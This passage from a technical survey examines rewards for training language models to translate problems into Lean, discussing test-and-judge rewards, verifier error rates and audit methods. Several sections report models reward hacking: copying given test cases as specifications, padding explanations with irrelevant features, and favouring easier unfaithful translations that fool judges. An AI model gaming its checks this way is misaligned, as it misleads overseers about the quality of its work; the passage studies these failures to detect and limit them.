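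Partial credit can also keep a model producing flawed answers. The same training included programming tasks, with a reward of 0.5 for a correct but slow program. In the larger model, slow programs rose to 67.4% of correct ones, then fell to 0.4% as fast programs became common enough to displace them. The smaller model found fewer fast programs, and 30.4% of its correct ones were still slow at the end of training.

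### Results, and what happened without the judges

On 300 exercises that Wang and colleagues kept for testing, reinforcement learning raised the larger model's first-attempt success rate from 18.7% to 65.7%, and the smaller model's from 10.1% to 58.6%. Claude Opus 5, the best frontier model they tested, reached 57.7%.

The test set uses the same kinds of tests and judges as the reward, so it favours a model trained on that reward. Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming problems, is more independent because it compares specifications with human-written references on test cases. Training raised the larger model's Verina score from 57.3% to 91.9% when the prompt included test cases. Without them, the trained model scored 84.5%.

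The score without test cases is the safer measure of understanding. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the smaller model with the tests but without the judges, and it learned to present the given test cases as the specification. Late in training, this reward accepted 84.7% of the model's specifications, but only 20.0% of its first attempts on the test set passed the full set of checks. On Verina, the model scored 88.4% with test cases in the prompt and 52.0% without them.

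Judges alone were not enough either. When the harness stopped running the tests, first-attempt success on specifications was 24.3%, compared with 34.9% for the full reward after about the same number of training problems. For programs, it was 34.4% compared with 65.0%. A judge can recognise a copied answer, but it is worse than a test at detecting plausible code that gives the wrong result.

### What the tests and proofs missed

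After training, Wang and colleagues tried to prove the agreement theorem for one accepted specification per exercise. They succeeded for 251 of 253 from the larger model and 246 of 248 from the smaller one, or 99.2% in both cases. Two of the researchers also reviewed 100 accepted specifications by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and found only 90 correct. Given the sample size, the true share correct could plausibly be between 83% and 94%.

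All ten errors were preconditions that left out limits on the input, such as a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits. The agreement theorem cannot reveal these errors, because it covers whatever inputs the model's own precondition allows. The tests include only a few invalid inputs, and the quality judge did not check the limits. The errors are fairly mild, since the conditions were still right for every input the exercise allowed.

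A more serious problem is that both conditions can be based on the same misreading of the exercise. When one of the authors reviewed the reference specifications for the 300 test exercises, nine of the errors were in files where the two conditions had already been proved to agree.

Proof attempts also exposed errors that the reviewer had missed. One specification contained a clause of the form `∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B`. Lean groups this as `(i < n → A) ↔ B`, whereas a reader would take it to mean that for each i below n, A holds exactly when B does. Under Lean's grouping, the left side is automatically true for every i that is not below n, so B must hold for all of those i. The specification therefore rejected every answer.

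The frozen tests can be wrong too. In four exercises, an input labelled invalid was valid, and the repair step narrowed the precondition to exclude it. Freezing the tests stops a model from changing them to suit its specification, but it also means that a correct specification has to be changed to fit a wrong test.

The method also needs problems in a suitable form. Wang and colleagues required each of their additional training problems to have an existing solution, at least three tests and a single accepted answer, and they removed inputs too large for Lean to run. Most theorems have no comparable tests or answers. The theorem about maxima covers every continuous function on every non-empty compact set, so no collection of examples could show whether a translation is faithful.

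### When a proof is evidence about meaning

For such theorems, a prover can supply evidence if somebody already knows whether the source is true, as in Cornish and colleagues' tests.

| Source | Lean proves the translation | Lean refutes the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be true | Weak evidence that it is faithful | It is unfaithful |
| Known to be false | It is unfaithful | Weak evidence that it is faithful |
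| Unknown | No evidence either way | No evidence either way |

If Lean finds neither a proof nor a refutation, the result is usually uninformative, because on hard problems Lean would also fail to prove many faithful translations. Failure to find a proof was more informative in Mohammad and Sheikh's benchmark, where it detected 62% of missing hypotheses and 46% of swapped quantifiers, but only 18% of changed types. It raised few false alarms, but the benchmark's faithful statements come from areas covered by Mathlib, where a short search can often find the theorem already proved.

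A reward for provable translations favours easier claims. Suppose eight translations of a hard problem pass both the type check and the judge. Six are faithful, and the prover fails on all of them. The other two leave out the difficult half of the problem, and the prover succeeds on both. If a proof earns the reward, the two incomplete translations get an advantage of +1.73 and the six faithful ones get −0.58. Training then reinforces the omission that the judge missed. Yu and colleagues take this risk in their second training stage.

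A reward for proving a known solution correct would likewise favour weak program specifications, because every program satisfies a specification that accepts all outputs. Wang and colleagues avoid this by leaving correctness proofs out of the reward and testing whether the specification rejects wrong answers.

Penalising a refutation is safer than rewarding a proof. A trainer can set the reward to 0 if Lean disproves the translation or derives a contradiction from its hypotheses, but only when the source is known to be true. This doesn't penalise a faithful translation of a hard theorem when the prover fails to prove it. The model could still avoid the penalty by writing something trivially true, which the judge would have to catch.

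### What is left for the judge

| Method | What somebody must supply | Questions that still require reading the source |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | A reference translation | Is the reference faithful? Is a rejected translation wrong, or did the search fail? |
| Probes | Related claims with expected results | Does each claim really follow from the source, and is its Lean version right? |
| Tests | Example inputs with right and wrong answers | Does the specification cover untested cases and all limits on the input? Does it state the problem or just copy the answers? |
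| Proof or refutation | Knowledge of whether the source is true | Does a true translation make the same claim as the source? |

A reference translation or a set of frozen tests needs checking only once per problem, however many attempts the model makes. During training, Wang and colleagues' larger model made 251,232 attempts to write or repair specifications, based on 8,281 exercises. People could review the tests for a good part of those exercises, but only an automatic judge could read all the attempts.

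## How far the combined reward limits reward hacking

When Huang and colleagues rewarded only outputs that passed both Lean and a judge, their translator avoided the collapses that followed when they removed either check. A trainer would like to conclude more than this, namely that a highly rewarded translation is probably faithful. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. Lean's type check is exact about whether an output is well formed.
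2. Only well-formed outputs can therefore earn a reward.
3. The judge rarely accepts a well-formed output that is unfaithful.
4. The judge stays this accurate while training optimises the translator against it.

The premises about Lean are the easiest to defend. The type check is exact as long as the harness is sound, and the known loopholes, such as the `apply?` bug in Vamshi and Yang's audit, mainly help provers rather than models that only write statements. If the trainer multiplies the two verdicts, only well-formed outputs earn a reward. *Mathesis* adds them instead, so it also rewards text that Lean rejects but the judge approves. When the type check is a strict gate and the judge answers yes or no, every accepted error is a well-formed Lean statement that the judge approved by mistake.

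### The share of rewarded outputs that are wrong

A judge that rejects nearly all unfaithful outputs can still reward many of them if the translator writes few faithful ones. Let π be the share of compiling outputs that are faithful, r the judge's recall and s its specificity. The share of rewarded outputs that are wrong is

(1 − π)(1 − s) / ((1 − π)(1 − s) + π·r)

Huang and colleagues measured a recall of 0.768 and a specificity of 0.935 for DeepSeek-V3 on ProofNet. The table applies these rates to 1,000 compiling outputs.

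| Faithful outputs | Faithful and accepted | Unfaithful and accepted | Share of rewarded outputs that are wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 38 | 62 | 62% |
| 200 | 154 | 52 | 25% |
| 500 | 384 | 33 | 8% |
| 800 | 614 | 13 | 2% |

The specificity of 0.935 may be too favourable, because it was measured on errors that a language model introduced on purpose. Xu and colleagues compared their judges with human annotation instead. On miniF2F, the judge that scored their finished outputs accepted 97.5% of correct outputs (recall) and rejected 97.9% of wrong ones (specificity). On ProofNet, it accepted 97.1% of correct outputs but rejected only 27.9% of wrong ones. Xu and colleagues count a rejection as a positive, so their "false positive" is a correct output that the judge rejects, and their "false negative" is a wrong output that it accepts.

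With a specificity of 27.9%, about 43% of rewarded outputs would be wrong even if half of all compiling outputs were faithful. Xu and colleagues' own system did better because most of its outputs were correct. Their published rates imply that about 12% of the annotated items on ProofNet were wrong, as were about 9% of the accepted items. The specificity figure is probably based on a small number of errors.

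Huang and colleagues' human audit gives a rough check on a trained translator. It implies that people would have rejected at least 23% of the outputs that the evaluator accepted. The evaluator was a weaker model than the judge used in training.

### How training changes the share

Training is supposed to make the translator's outputs more faithful, which would move it down the table. Whether this happens depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

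If its mistakes are random, training still favours faithful outputs on average, and the share of wrong ones falls.

Now suppose the judge's mistakes are systematic, so that it always accepts certain wrong translations and rewards them as much as correct ones. If training starts from the row with 200 faithful outputs, removes everything the judge rejects and keeps the accepted outputs in the same proportions, 75% of the translator's outputs will be faithful. Applying the judge's original recall and specificity to this better translator would give an estimate that only 3% of its rewarded outputs are wrong, but the true figure would still be 25%. The judge has not changed, but its specificity on this translator's outputs is now 0, because the only unfaithful outputs left are ones it accepts.

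The argument therefore depends mainly on the judge staying accurate during training. Real training also changes the proportions among accepted outputs, which can make the result better or worse than 25%.

### When accepted errors grow

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a condition for this change. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, called the verifier, gives each output 1 or 0. The product of Lean's verdict and a yes-or-no judge's verdict is a verifier of this kind.

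The analysis assumes that the verifier stays fixed and accepts every correct output, and that training moves the model's parameters smoothly in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G, H, N | Correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs |
| p | The probability that the verifier accepts an output |
| q | The share of accepted outputs that are errors |
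| d_G, d_H, d_N | For each group, the change in parameters that raises the logarithm of its probability fastest |

As long as all three groups have positive probability, the share q grows exactly when

(d_H − d_G)·(d_G − d_N) + q‖d_H − d_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive when changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also tend to favour accepted errors over correct outputs. Suppose correct translations are shorter than rejected ones, and accepted errors are shorter still because they omit a hypothesis. Learning to write shorter statements could then favour these errors over correct translations. If correct translations instead differ from rejected ones mainly by including every hypothesis, learning to include them all favours correct translations over these errors, and leakage is negative.

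The second term, called hack bias, is never negative and reflects the errors' own contribution to the reward. If the directions stay the same, it grows with q, so accepted errors can make further accepted errors more likely.

In the paper's simplest example, each group contains one possible output with its own adjustable parameter. Training then raises the ratio of accepted errors to correct outputs if the errors are already more common, and lowers it if they are less common. With Huang and colleagues' rates, the ratio would fall when 20% of compiling outputs are faithful (52 accepted errors and 154 accepted correct outputs per thousand), but rise when 5% are (62 and 38). The threshold is about 8%. A real network shares its parameters among all outputs, so this threshold is only an illustration, but it suggests why a weak starting model is risky.

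A growing share of errors does not always mean that the model is getting worse. If acceptance rises from 20% to 60% while q rises from 25% to 40%, correct outputs rise from 15% to 36% of the total. If acceptance then reaches 70% and q reaches 55%, correct outputs fall to 31.5%. Writing p′ and q′ for the rates of change, correctness falls when

p·q′ > (1 − q)·p′

The left side is the loss from the shift towards errors, and the right side is the gain from higher acceptance.

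Moya and colleagues tested the theory on a small artificial problem with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each, so they could compute every probability exactly. The verifier accepted two thirds of answers at the start. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong, training improved both reward and correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout training.

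Further runs all started with a share of 30% and a hack bias of 1.2, and differed only in the features of the rejected answers. Correctness began to fall early with leakage of +1 and later with −1, but did not fall with −3. In autoformalisation, the rejected group includes everything that fails Lean's type check. The check may therefore influence which accepted outputs training favours, although it does not test their meaning.

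### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues also prove that a trainer cannot, in general, detect accepted errors from the training record, even one that contains every prompt, output, reward and parameter update. Suppose two runs make the same random choices, but every accepted output is correct in the first and some are errors in the second. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the model receives the same updates. The records are therefore identical, and any alarm based on them will go off in both runs or in neither.

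Knowing that some accepted outputs are errors does not reveal which ones. Suppose we swap the labels of all accepted outputs, so that correct ones become errors and errors become correct. The record stays the same, so a guess about any particular output is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. Nor can any adjustment computed from the record guarantee fewer errors without reducing correct outputs, because an update that did so under one labelling would reduce correct outputs without reducing errors under the other.

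These limits also apply to the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. If the average divergence is K, the probability of accepted errors can differ between the two models by at most √(K/2), or ten percentage points for K = 0.02. The penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction, so it can pull a model that has improved on the reference back towards more errors.

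The proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every possible pattern of errors, but a monitor may still work on a particular task if it uses other information. That information can come from a person who compares the Lean statement with its source, or from a prover that refutes the translation of a theorem known to be true.

### Training against verifiers with known flaws

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied a task where a program can compute the true reward. In the task, rules allow or block a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can find every minimal set of features that determines a decision. A language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain decisions by citing the features responsible. The true reward is higher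 when the model cites relevant features and lower when it cites irrelevant ones.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained the model against several deliberately flawed verifiers while the exact program also scored every attempt. Before this training, the model scored 0.731 on rules set aside for testing. The table gives the exact score after training, with two figures where they ran the training twice.

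| Verifier used in training | Exact score after training |
|---|---:|
| The exact program | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks that the cited features determine the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks that the answer cites the relevant features | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

The two verifiers with the lowest exact scores do not penalise irrelevant features. The model learned to cite more of them, and one late explanation listed eight features when only three determined the decision. These verifiers gave the trained models 0.940 and 0.974 on the test rules, far above the exact scores. A judge of Lean statements would have a similar weakness if it checked only that every condition in the source appears in the translation. It would not penalise extra hypotheses, even if they contradicted the others and made the theorem vacuous.

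The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. Nearly every attempt got the decision right, so all attempts in a group usually earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm, which is the best evidence here that a judge can remain useful under training. The researchers had measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, which matters because GRPO compares outputs within a group. The judge did so 9% of the time and, on average, scored explanations slightly too low. In the main set of runs, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking.

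The judge result comes from one run of 150 steps. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first flawed verifier in ten more runs, using other software, models and settings. Training with the flawed verifier gave a lower exact score than training with the exact program every time, but the gap was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 originally. They could not explain why the gap was smaller. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than its size, and nobody knows how closely the effect carries over to Lean.

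### Revising until every check passes

Repeated revision also selects outputs that pass imperfect checks, but it doesn't change the model. In Xu and colleagues' system, a model drafts a formalisation and revises it up to five times in response to criticism from a prover and several judges. The system stops as soon as a version passes every check.

The bound on how much harm an additional check can do assumes that the sequence of drafts is the same with and without the check. In practice, a new check also changes the feedback and therefore the later drafts.

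A second bound limits how often the system can turn a correct draft into a wrong one. The system stops when a draft passes every check, so a correct draft can end up wrong only if a check rejects it. The share of problems that start correct and end wrong is therefore at most the share that start correct but fail a check. On e-SNLI, a set of everyday inferences formalised in Isabelle, 8% of problems started correct and ended wrong, while 24% started correct but failed a check. On ProofNet, the shares were 0% and 16%. All four percentages are multiples of four, which suggests samples of only 25 problems.

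Some of the damage comes from the system's rule for keeping revisions, which accepts a revision that brings the draft closer to passing the prover even if a judge flags a new change in meaning. Xu and colleagues traced five cases on the Lean datasets in which a revision lost the source's meaning. The rule had kept three of these revisions because they improved the prover's result, two of them despite warnings from the judges. In the remaining two of the five cases, no judge raised a new warning. The same was true of all eight cases on e-SNLI, including one where a revision added the premise that x is human.

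Putting prover progress first resembles a ladder reward, which gives partial credit for compiling. A strict product rewards such progress only if the judge also approves, so it does not help when the judge misses a change in meaning.

Revision still helped overall. In the human annotation, correct formalisations rose from 52% to 60% on ProofNet and from 60% to 76% on miniF2F. When Xu and colleagues removed the judge that compares each statement with its source, more problems ended with a wrong output that passed the remaining checks. On ProofNet their share rose from 9.0% to 15.2%, and on e-SNLI it went from 10.7% up to 28.0%. Another language model scored these outputs, so its errors affect the figures.

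None of this measures what happens under reinforcement learning. A harmful revision on its own affects one problem, but rewarding it would make the model more likely to repeat the same change on others.

### Stronger, additional and held-out judges

A stronger judge lowers the share of rewarded outputs that are wrong at the start of training. If 20% of compiling outputs are faithful, raising the judge's specificity from 0.935 to 0.985 at the same recall lowers that share from 25% to 7%. One way to try this is to train a specialised judge, as in *CriticLean*. However, such a judge learns from a fixed collection of errors, and the translator can later produce errors outside it.

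Using several judges helps less if they miss the same errors. In Xu and colleagues' data, the judge that looked for missing claims also missed 92% of the unfaithful outputs that the statement judge had missed. Disagreement between judges can still show people which outputs to check. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 judge outputs from all versions of their agent, and it accepted 712 of the 774 that their two main judges had accepted. A person could start by checking the other 62, although this would not find errors that all three judges miss.

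A held-out judge scores the translator but plays no part in training. If the training judge's approval rises much faster than the held-out judge's, the translator may be exploiting the training judge. Hirtz and colleagues saw such a gap after only five rounds of revision. A small gap is weaker evidence that the translator is not exploiting the training judge, because both judges may accept the same errors. If the trainer uses the held-out judge to choose between versions of the translator, that judge becomes part of the selection. Hirtz and colleagues also had a model check whether translations revealed answers that the problem asks the solver to find, and they counted drafts with more than one "sorry", which can hide missing definitions.

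### Audits with true labels

In Moya and colleagues' method, human audits establish whether accepted outputs are correct, which cannot be determined from the training record. The trainer uses the audited errors to estimate which parameter changes make errors more likely. It then adjusts the update in the opposite direction, leaving out the part of the correction that would slow the rise in acceptance.

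Let g be the direction that raises acceptance fastest and h the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest. The correction is −λ·h⊥, where h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to g and λ sets the strength. Accepted errors become less likely when

λ‖h⊥‖² > h·g

The right side is how strongly the verifier alone pushes the model towards errors. Assuming the verifier accepts every correct output, the acceptance rate is the rate of correct outputs plus the rate of accepted errors. If the acceptance rate does not fall and the rate of accepted errors does, the rate of correct outputs must rise. The guarantee requires the audits to cover every error the model currently produces, but partial audits can also work if the audited errors point in a similar direction to the rest.

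Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model had to replace six digits according to given rules, producing a twelve-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong earlier. Supervised training first taught the model to produce correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, followed by 20 rounds of GRPO.

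| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted output audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with about a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter took an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. Removing the step that protects acceptance slowed early improvement but gave a similar final result, with 98.4% correct under full auditing.

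This task is much easier to audit than autoformalisation. The experiment was built around one main error, copying the hint, and a program supplied perfect labels. Translators make many kinds of error, so auditing for missing hypotheses may do little about misused definitions. People also disagree about whether a translation is faithful. In Zhang and colleagues' study of outputs from Aristotle, pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of cases.

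Real judges also reject some correct outputs, which the guarantee assumes never happens. Total correctness then includes faithful outputs that earn no reward. Suppose an update adds three percentage points to the share of outputs that are faithful and accepted, but takes five from the share that are faithful and rejected. Total correctness falls by two points, even if accepted errors also fall. The growth condition still applies among accepted outputs, and the limits on the training record remain. A trainer who audits only accepted outputs would miss the drop in correctness, so some audits should cover rejected outputs that compile.

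Another obstacle is that experts could audit only a tiny fraction of the attempts in a training run as large as Wang and colleagues'. The method compensates for unaudited outputs by giving more weight to audited ones. If experts audit one accepted output in a thousand, each error they find counts a thousand times, which makes the correction very noisy.

Smaller audits can still estimate the share of errors, but if an error occurs in 1% of accepted outputs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it. Measuring a change in the error rate takes more labels than finding examples of errors. With 100 outputs audited before training and 100 after, an increase from 8% to 16% would fall just within the 95% margin of error of about nine points.

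Lean can extend a human label from one output to others that it certifies as equivalent. Zhang and colleagues compared 40 outputs that an expert had confirmed with accepted outputs for the same statements from other versions of their agent. Lean certified 113 of the 183 pairs as equivalent, including 67 in which the two outputs were written differently. The expert would then need to examine only the remaining 70 outputs.

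### Refreshing the judge

Audits can also improve the judge during training. Wang and colleagues found that accepted specifications often left out limits on the input. A trainer who found the same problem could add a check for those limits to the judge's prompt. If the error patterns were harder to describe, the trainer could retrain the judge on the newly found errors.

The judge also needs examples of faithful outputs that it rejected. With the newest translators, GPT-5.2's main fault was already that it was too strict, and refreshing such a judge only on errors it had accepted could make it stricter still. If another language model supplies the labels, the refreshed judge may learn that model's mistakes.

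Moya and colleagues' analysis assumes a fixed verifier, so it gives no guarantee for a judge that changes during training. After each update to the judge, the trainer would have to measure its recall and specificity again on the translator's current outputs and on the kind of mathematics being translated. Xu and colleagues' statement judge had a specificity of 90% on the contest problems in miniF2F but 27% on the undergraduate problems in ProofNet, so a good result on the first would not be enough to approve it for the second.
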